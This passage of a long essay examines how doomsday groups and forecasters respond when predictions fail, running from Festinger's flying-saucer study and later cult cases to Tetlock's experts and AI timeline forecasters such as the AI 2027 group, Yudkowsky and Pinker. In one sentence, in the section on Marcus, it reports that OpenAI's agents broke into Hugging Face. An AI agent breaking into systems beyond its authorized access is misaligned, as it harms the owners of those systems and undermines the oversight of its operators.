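The observers had also influenced the events they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first explanation ("pretty dense all right") and went outside, where he told Laughead he was losing his faith. Laughead answered, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back in and declared his doubts were gone, and Martin then wrote the Christmas message. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a prophetic dream about a flood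 and pretended to receive messages from space. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to stop investigating.

Kelly's evidence against the claimed rise in recruiting is strong, because it comes from notes that the psychologists wrote or commissioned. His claim that belief in the prophecy ended is less certain. Laughead told the same magazine editor, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a reinterpretation than a retraction. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, and they and Martin went on believing in messages from space. Kelly answers that the psychologists' theory was about the failed prophecy, not about flying saucers in general. That is a fair reading, but it means Martin gave up one belief and kept most of the others.

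Some readers dispute Kelly's most serious charge, that the three psychologists knew their account was false, arguing that interfering with a group is not the same as lying about it. The notes show that the psychologists left out evidence they had, but they may have been too attached to their theory to see that it mattered. Kelly may also overstate Riecken's influence. Martin had already produced the explanation that Riecken mocked, so she would probably have found some way to excuse the failure without him.

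### Two groups in fallout shelters

In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the finding. They studied a Christian group called the Church of the True Word, whose prophet, Mrs Shepard, expected a nuclear attack. According to the summary in *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), 103 of the 135 believers who went into fallout shelters stayed underground for 42 days, until Mrs Shepard told them to come out. They kept their faith, saying that God had been testing them and using them to warn an indifferent world. But they made no effort to win converts, although they had many opportunities. Hardyck and Braden suggested that believers might recruit only if they have little support from one another or if outsiders ridicule them.

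Balch and colleagues then found a group that met all five of Festinger's conditions. It was a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i faith, led by Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana. Jensen announced that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter, and some had gone heavily into debt to build and stock their shelters. Jensen let the researchers study the group, and they waited in the shelters with his followers.

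When 5:55 passed, hardly anyone mentioned it. Some people slipped out, and others went to a restaurant and made small talk. Jensen soon set new dates and urged his followers to teach more than ever, but when he brought a large box of books to their first meeting after the failure, nobody took one. The members had recruited eagerly before the date but stopped afterward. Festinger's theory predicts the opposite, and this group met the theory's conditions unusually well.

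The sect survived and kept making predictions. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) counts twenty between 1979 and 1995. Jensen made the first two, and his second was that Halley's comet would hit the Earth. His deputy, Neal Chase, made the other eighteen, mostly about a nuclear bomb destroying New York. After each failure the two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected, sending out more press releases and offering an explanation: the event had happened spiritually, they had miscalculated, God had granted more time, or the prediction had been a test. One of Chase's dates for the bomb was 29 November 1992. When terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he found a biblical phrase about "a season and a time" and argued that a season meant three months. In 1994, after several more failures, he claimed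 "a 100 percent track record".

None of Jensen's followers left for six months after the 1980 failure, and those who left later usually blamed doctrinal disputes or personal quarrels. The members who stayed made fewer preparations for each new date and began excusing failures in advance, for instance by saying that Jensen was only a man and could be mistaken. By 1996 Balch and colleagues could find only one member who still put much weight on the predictions. The others still believed in Jensen's mission, but had become absorbed in committees, a television show and the group's other everyday business.

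### Jehovah's Witnesses and Harold Camping

The Watch Tower Society, which directs the Jehovah's Witnesses, calculated in the 1960s that six thousand years of human history would end in the autumn of 1975. It never said outright that Armageddon would come then, but many Witnesses expected it, and some sold their homes or put off medical treatment. Annual baptisms fell from about 295,000 in 1975 to about 95,000 in 1978, and total membership shrank slightly. In 1980 the society expressed regret for raising expectations. By then membership was growing again, and it is now about nine million.

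Kelly cites Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review of the Witnesses' earlier prophecies and Richard Singelenberg's study of Dutch Witnesses after 1975, which both found that failed dates reduced recruiting. George Chryssides questions the word "failure", arguing in *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010) that the society doesn't share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction that can turn out false. That may explain how Witnesses remained loyal, but someone who sold a house because of the date had treated it as a prediction.

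Camping's followers, who had turned down money payable after 21 May 2011, had a less ambiguous date. Two days after it passed, Camping said that God had judged the world spiritually on 21 May and would still destroy it on 21 October. After that date passed too, he wrote to his listeners in March 2012, admitting that he had been wrong, calling his claim about the date sinful and saying he had no interest in finding another date. His radio network later sold several of its largest stations.

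Nobody followed a representative sample of Camping's audience, so the best evidence comes from reporters. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker who had spent $140,000 of his savings on advertisements, stood in Times Square at the predicted hour and told reporters he didn't understand why nothing had happened. The journalist Tom Bartlett interviewed believers before the date and again over the following year. Some were angry or embarrassed, and some thought the judgement had been spiritual. One man insisted he had never claimed to be certain, and seemed surprised when Bartlett read him the transcript of their earlier interview.

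The table compares the cases.

| Group and date | Who left | Who reinterpreted the failure | Recruiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothy Martin's group, 1954 | Some that night, and the group soon broke up | Martin and her closest followers, at least for some days | Rose sharply according to the book, but not according to Kelly |
| Church of the True Word | 32 of 135 came out of the shelters early | Most of those who stayed | None |
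| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Nobody for six months, but the groups in two states disbanded | Jensen and the members who stayed | Jensen called for more, but members stopped |
| Jensen's sect, 1990s | More than before, mostly for other reasons | Jensen and Chase every time, while many members lost interest in the dates | Leaders issued more press releases, and members carried on as usual |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | Enough to shrink the membership slightly | The leadership, which later admitted some fault | Baptisms fell by two-thirds in three years |
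| Camping's followers, 2011 | Unknown | Camping until October, and some followers for longer | No known rise |

Doomsday groups often reinterpreted the prediction after the date passed, but they rarely stepped up recruiting. The clearest examples of people who did are leaders whose own reputations depended on the prediction.

### How often such groups survive

Scholars of religion have long said that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. J. Gordon Melton argued in a 1985 review that outsiders pay too much attention to the prediction. Members also have other beliefs, friendships and rituals, so one failure needn't destroy the group, and Melton thought such tests tended to strengthen it. In a later review, Dawson (1999) warned against relying on Martin's group and thought Festinger had overemphasised recruiting, but agreed that many groups survive.

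Kelly (2025) disagrees in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, arguing that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group ends. In his article on Martin, he reports that of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and another's fate can't be verified. He also reports that Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although Dawson's own source acknowledged that it no longer existed.

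Kelly also thinks the published cases are a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to hear of groups that still exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups see their prophecies fail and 30 survive. If scholars study 60% of the survivors but only 10% of the groups that dissolved, they will write about 18 groups that survived and 7 that dissolved. Survivors will then make up 72% of the published cases but only 30% of all the groups.

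Kelly's title claims more than this evidence can support. To show that a failed prophecy makes a group break up, we would need to know how long similar groups last without one. Kelly himself cites a historian's finding that local flying saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months, so Martin's group might have broken up by the following summer anyway. Some groups have also survived a failed prophecy and grown very large. The Seventh-day Adventists, for example, grew out of the Millerites, who had expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The Adventists decided that the date was right but that it marked the start of a judgement in heaven.

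Kelly allows for such cases. He finds that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a source many other people accept, such as the Bible, than if they relied on one person's visions. The Millerites could blame their own arithmetic and keep trusting the Bible, but when the flood Martin predicted didn't come, that cast doubt on her only source.

### Cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

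Festinger called the discomfort of holding two inconsistent thoughts cognitive dissonance, and argued that people try to reduce it by changing one of them. In 1959 he and Merrill Carlsmith tested the idea by asking students to do a dull task and then tell another person that it was fun. They paid some students $20 and others $1, and those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, while the students paid only $1 had to persuade themselves that they had told the truth.

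Later researchers usually varied how free people were to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect in one such experiment in 1983, but with only ten people in each group. In 2024, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). They recruited 4,898 people and kept 3,822 for the main analysis.

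The researchers told students that their university was considering an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for it after an experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse. A second group did the same without the reminder. A third group got the reminder but wrote about other topics that the university should look into. If Festinger's successors were right, the first group should have favoured the policy more than the second afterwards, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they had written.

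| Average rating | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Told to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder did make students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Both groups that argued for the policy became somewhat more favourable to it and felt more conflicted than the third group. That could be a simpler kind of dissonance that doesn't depend on free choice, or the students may have spent five minutes thinking of arguments and found some of them convincing. Among the students who argued for the policy after the reminder, those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to it, which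 is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives people to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues point out that they hadn't designed the study to test this.

Sleegers (2024) replied to commentaries on the study in *When Replication Fails*, concluding that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability, partly because so many earlier studies were too small. Another commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies.

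The replication has little direct bearing on doomsday groups. A student who spends five minutes defending higher fees hasn't given up a job or built a shelter, so people like Laughead could show a large effect even if students in the laboratory show none. But the laboratory result is no longer a reason to trust *When Prophecy Fails*. The claim about recruiting has to rest on the field studies, which mostly contradict it.

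### Whether AI believers resemble a doomsday group

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that fear of AI had developed into a cult, with all the hallmarks of an apocalyptic religious movement. He invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if people agree with him, but the comparison has some basis. Many believers belong to a close community with its own vocabulary and a few revered writers. They expect an event that will end ordinary history, and some have given up careers or shares because of it.

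In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal, whether good, bad or silly, will drift towards cultish behaviour unless it constantly works to resist. If he is right, signs of such behaviour among believers in AI catastrophe would be a reason for them to change how they run their community, but would be little evidence about AI.

In another essay that year, Yudkowsky used *When Prophecy Fails* to explain how a group can become more extreme after a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five members are 90% sure of a prophecy and five are 40% sure, for an average of 65%. The date passes, everyone's confidence falls by ten points, and the five doubters leave. The remaining members average 80%. An observer would think the failure had strengthened the group's faith, though every member had become less sure. Kelly's findings undercut Yudkowsky's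 main example, but departures can still raise a group's average confidence in this way. Believers and sceptics could both check whether the moderates in their own circles have been leaving.

Some AI believers meet the first, second and fifth of Festinger's five conditions, since they are deeply convinced, have made sacrifices and support one another. Most don't meet the third, because they have given no date by which everyone will be dead. All these studies cover what believers did when a predicted date passed. An undated forecast has no such moment, so we can't learn from them how its believers would react.

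AI forecasts that give no date resemble those of some religious groups. The Adventists' refusal to name a date, for instance, protects them from another disappointment like the one in 1844. It would be suspicious if AI believers had also dropped their dates after the dates failed. At least one of them did once give a date. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and by default wipe out humanity, as Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in 2022. Yudkowsky abandoned that view well before 2010, and he has told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. He didn't explain away the failure as Chase did, but he was wrong about a technology he expected to kill everyone, and that is a reason to be wary of his confidence.

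Believers who give dates will provide better tests. Shlegeris's forecast expires in November 2027, and Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan ends in 2030. The followers of Jensen and Camping are a poor guide to how someone who gave a forecast only a 20% chance should respond when its date passes, but a better guide for someone who was nearly certain. The *AI 2027* forecasters have already graded some of their own predictions in public, which Jensen and Chase never did.

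Believers may react badly when a date passes, but their reaction is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable when they made it. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière because some scientists feared a catastrophic eruption. It never came, and the scientists quarrelled bitterly in public. An investigator judging whether the warning was justified would look at the earthquakes and gases the scientists had measured beforehand, not at how they behaved afterwards. For AI, the equivalent is the evidence about what training does to a system's goals and whether people could correct a dangerous system.

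The comparison with cults also applies to AI sceptics, though it is usually made about people who forecast catastrophe. If dissonance makes people defend a failed forecast, it should also affect a sceptic who has spent years telling the public that AI is mostly hype and then sees a new model do something he said no model would do.

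## How experts change their minds when forecasts miss

Political experts often explain away their failed forecasts too, though with better arguments than most doomsday groups. Tetlock spent nearly two decades recording how they do it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them.

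Tetlock also asked some of the experts to say, before the outcome was known, how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work in a country, how likely each outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. He used these numbers to calculate how far each expert's confidence should move after the outcome. Later he asked the experts how confident they were and compared their answers with the calculation.

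Experts readily became more confident when events went their way, but how much they revised their views after a miss depended on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who explain most things by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes made roughly three-fifths of the downward revision that their own probability estimates implied, and hedgehogs only about a fifth. Experts also tended to remember giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so they felt less need to revise.

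### Three defences and when they are fair

Experts who had been wrong offered several defences. Some said they had been almost right. People who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. People who had expected Quebec to leave Canada pointed to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by 49.4% to 50.6%. Others said that only the timing was off, and that Quebec would leave eventually. Still others said that the conditions for their forecast had not been met. For example, an economist who had predicted that a government's reforms would succeed might say that the government never really carried them out. Experts used these defences far more often when they had been wrong than when they had been right, and those who relied on them most revised their beliefs least.

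An undated conditional forecast has the last two defences built in. It has no deadline to miss, and if its condition is vague, a defender can always say that the condition hasn't been met. Its believers never have to make excuses for it, and that can be mistaken for a record of accurate forecasting.

The defences are sometimes true, so the table gives a test for each, with an invented example from each side of the AI dispute.

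| Defence | Fair if | A believer might say | A sceptic might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was almost right" | Outsiders agree that it was close, and the forecaster gives opponents credit for their near misses too | An AI agent nearly caused a disaster | The new model passed the test but still makes silly mistakes |
| "Only the timing was off" | The forecaster had given later dates a substantial probability, and now names a new one | Superintelligence will come a few years later | Progress will level off a few years later |
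| "The conditions were not met" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand, and a neutral person can check that it failed | The companies slowed down | The developers did more than make the model bigger |

In 2031, the second defence is fair from someone who said 60% by 2030 and 90% by 2040, but not from someone who said 95% by 2030.

### What good revision looks like

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied how people revised their forecasts in a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics (*Small Steps to Accuracy*, 2020). The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts. Weaker forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters also looked at more information and scored higher on open-mindedness, so part of the pattern reflects their personal traits. Most of the questions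 had answers within months, unlike questions about extinction.

People also accept correction more readily than many readers assume. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added that investigators had found no stockpiles. Conservative students who read this correction became more likely to believe in the weapons, which became famous as the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019). When the four researchers later worked together to test corrections of Donald Trump's claims, his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed.

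If people on both sides of the AI dispute behave like those supporters, most will admit that a date has passed or that a model can now do arithmetic, and keep their wider view. That may be reasonable, since one missed date is often weak evidence. It becomes evasion when a forecaster never pays anything for a miss. Four signs help to tell the two apart:

- The forecaster announces the change.
- They name what caused it.
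- The new forecast is as exact as the old one.
- Over several years, their probabilities move in both directions.

The last sign follows from the rule that a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. A forecaster whose revisions always go the same way could have predicted the next one and should have made it already. But the rule applies to the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, not to the median date, which tends to move later even when the forecaster is honest. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the median date stays about 6.6 years away until it happens. Meanwhile, the chance that it happens by a fixed deadline falls, from 65% when the deadline is ten years away to 41% after five years without the event.

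### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its dates more often than almost anyone else in the dispute. Alexander announced the group's scenario in April 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Later forecasts are mostly about an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

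| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes the human level in mid-2027 (a scenario set in the group's most likely year, not its median) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The group's timelines are slightly shorter again |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not by the end of 2027 |

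The rows don't all describe the same kind of AI, so the gap between the April 2025 date and the late-2029 median doesn't measure the size of a revision. The press made a related mistake. In January 2026 Dnes.bg published a Bulgarian article, based on a *Guardian* report, whose headline said that AI's destruction of humanity had been postponed (*Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*). The article itself explains that the new forecast gave no date for that. The forecast put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, later than Kokotajlo's own median would suggest. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in such reports. Their online model had been showing results based on Lifland's assumptions, and to reduce the confusion it now shows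 Kokotajlo's by default. Comparing an earlier forecast from one of these two men with a later forecast from the other would show a revision that neither made.

Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast date in that period. Dnes.bg quotes him as writing that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the *Guardian* that many other people had pushed their dates back too, because they had realised how uneven AI's performance was.

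Three months later the dates moved the other way. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project reminds readers that it had promised to update in both directions, then gives its reasons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had been extrapolating the length of task that an AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, and people disagreed about whether the trend would speed up. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extrapolate that speedup minus one. With invented numbers, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and an automated coder would make them work five times as fast, the speedup minus one has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings.

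A forecaster who changes method and result together could be picking the method that gives the answer they want. Here the dates barely moved, and the group had published the weaknesses of its old method, so there is little reason to suspect the group of doing that.

The November revision followed a report by METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research, and judged events to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

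thezvi thought the new dates moved in the right direction but still gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less than an even chance. He also thought that people who made large revisions should have made them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the acceleration. By the standard of frequent small steps that is a fair criticism. But companies that profit from seeming close to a breakthrough are not neutral witnesses, and someone who waited for outside investigators had a defensible reason to discount them until then.

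Other evidence from the same month suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable figures, so he and METR mostly measured different things at different companies. Both could be right if AI makes research much faster but still fails at long, messy jobs. In that case, forecasters who moved their dates earlier because of METR's findings should move them somewhat later because of Naam's.

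The group shows all four signs of honest revision in its forecasts of timing. Its position on the deaths is harder to follow, because the scenario dated them to mid-2030 and the January forecast had no counterpart to that date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agreed that the timing of superhuman AI and the general shape of events were meant to be reasonable, while many of the specific details were unlikely. On that reading, mid-2030 was one of the details, so the group had not quite made a forecast of the deaths that it could withdraw.

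### Yudkowsky's retreat from dates

Yudkowsky has publicly changed his mind about large questions, but his forecasts have become less exact since 1999, when he made a dated forecast about nanotechnology. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he argued that naming particular years harmed people's thinking, though he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". The claim in his 2025 book has no date.

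He has also admitted that GPT-4 surprised him, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that it was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get. In saying so he conceded part of Barnett and colleagues' complaint that he failed to anticipate language models, but he added that it made him worry about the next model. In 2017 he had counted AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, as evidence for his view that AI can improve very abruptly. AlphaGo Zero fitted his expectations and GPT-4 didn't, yet neither made him less afraid. Both could be genuine reasons for worry, but a reader would still want to know what result would have reassured him. A long plateau in AI's abilities is the obvious candidate, and his record would be easier to judge if he had said in advance how long a plateau would have to last to reassure him, and by how much.

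Eliezer Yudkowsky's odds on the mathematics Olympiad and his bet with Bryan Caplan are exceptions, because both have deadlines and in both he agreed on what result would count against him.

### What Pinker predicted about language models

In his open letter, Alexander accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at each new generation of GPT, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Pinker's own fullest statement of his view is a 2022 essay, which Aaronson published with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

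The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been collecting silly mistakes by language models. In Alexander's example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't correctly count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker asked whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He argued that these systems had no model of the world, and that enormous amounts of training text could at best compensate for this. He also admitted that his intuitions about what such networks could do had already proved wrong.

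Alexander is right that this doubt was misplaced. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and later models solved much harder problems. But he overstates what Pinker had said. Pinker predicted improvement ("better and better gadgets") and doubted one particular route to it. He also said "perhaps", which allowed that he might be wrong. Suppose "I doubt it" meant a 30% chance and Alexander would have said 90% (both numbers are invented). The result is then three times as likely on Alexander's view as on Pinker's, so a reader who had trusted them equally to understand language models should now give Alexander's view 75%. This should lower the reader's trust in Pinker, but far less than Alexander's tone suggests, and only on AI's abilities.

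Pinker could partly use the third defence. He had contrasted making models bigger with adding other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge or explicit logical reasoning, and developers have since given models search tools and special training in reasoning. The defence works less well for GPT-4, which solved the trophy problem before developers made most of these additions.

He also said beforehand that even if the blunders disappeared, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, a concept he considered meaningless. So nobody can accuse him of making this up later to excuse a failure, but he also named no result that would have counted against him on the larger question. In the same essay he wrote that there would be "no omnipotent superintelligence", and he listed AGI and existential threats among the things that would not come. One clear case would refute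 a denial like that, but nobody expects an omnipotent machine, and no machine could qualify as AGI if the concept is meaningless.

Pinker's statements in 2023 were again more careful than the summary of them. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes him as expecting that devices would "probably always" exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. Alexander quotes another remark from that year, that Pinker doubted AI would "improve exponentially". Whether Pinker was wrong depends on the scale, because METR's measure of task length has grown exponentially, but the same progress can look linear on a different scale.

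Pinker opened his November reply to Alexander by quoting the scenario's account of how AI kills everyone and remarking that 2027 was about six weeks away. It was fair to hold the forecasters to their own text, but the start of 2027 doesn't test their forecast, because the deaths in the scenario come in 2030 and the forecasters' medians were later than 2027. A failed forecast by believers also wouldn't make a sceptic's failed forecast right. To complete the revision he began in 2022, Pinker would have to say what he now thinks language models lack and name something they will still be unable to do by a particular year.

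### Other sceptics and the forecasting panel

Marcus came closer to giving a deadline. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he quotes the writer Casey Mock's judgement that believers' predictions have been wrong almost without exception, and adds a passage from his own unpublished draft of summer 2025. The draft lists about a dozen faults of language models, such as miscounting letters, breaking the rules of chess and inventing facts. He wrote that expecting developers to solve all his concerns within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That window closes between the summers of 2027 and 2028, so readers will be able to check the forecast. But it is a safe one, because he wrote "all" and a single remaining fault would prove him right. He had also been "hard-pressed" to find any domain in which language models truly acted on their own, but within about a year OpenAI's agents had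 broken into Hugging Face.

Hanania makes a cleaner concession in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that people who predicted very fast improvement "have clearly been correct", and cites a long record of claims that AI would never do something it then did. He still doubts that AI will transform the world, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. He is right to separate AI's improvement from its effects on the world. But sceptics also have to answer the question "How much longer do we have to wait", and he doesn't say how many more years without upheaval would confirm his view, or how much upheaval would refute it.

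The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does give dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which asked a looser question about AGI, the superforecasters had expected it much later than the experts did. They seem to have moved further than the experts since then, though the different wording prevents an exact comparison. Between the two surveys they had seen AI reach most of the results they had thought unlikely, including gold at the Olympiad. The institute thought in 2026 that the revision might be too small, because recent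 benchmark results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

### One revision in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. At the end of 2026, a believer is 70% confident in a fast view of AI progress over a slow one. She thinks there is a 60% chance that an automated coder will arrive by the end of 2027 if the fast view is right, and a 10% chance if the slow view is right. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the fast view is right, because there would be less time to correct mistakes, and at 10% if the slow view is right.

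If no automated coder arrives, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and her odds on the fast view fall from 7:3 to roughly even. If one does arrive, the ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and her odds rise to 14:1.

| | Now | If it arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the fast view | 70% | 93% | 51% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 24% | 28.7% | 20.2% |

Suppose the year ends without an automated coder and she lowers her confidence only from 70% to 66%. She has then made about a fifth of the revision that follows from her own numbers, which is how Tetlock's hedgehogs behaved. The calculation already allows for a late coder, because she gave the fast view a 40% chance of producing none by the deadline. If she revises less on the grounds that only the timing was off, she counts the same excuse twice. She could fairly stay at 70% if she had made the forecast conditional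 on companies not slowing down and they had then paused for most of the year.

The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who accepts the same conditional probabilities but gives the fast view only 20%. If the automated coder arrives on time, his confidence in the fast view should rise to 60%. If he says instead that the machine is impressive but not really intelligent, and moves to 28%, he too has made only a fifth of the revision that his own probabilities require.
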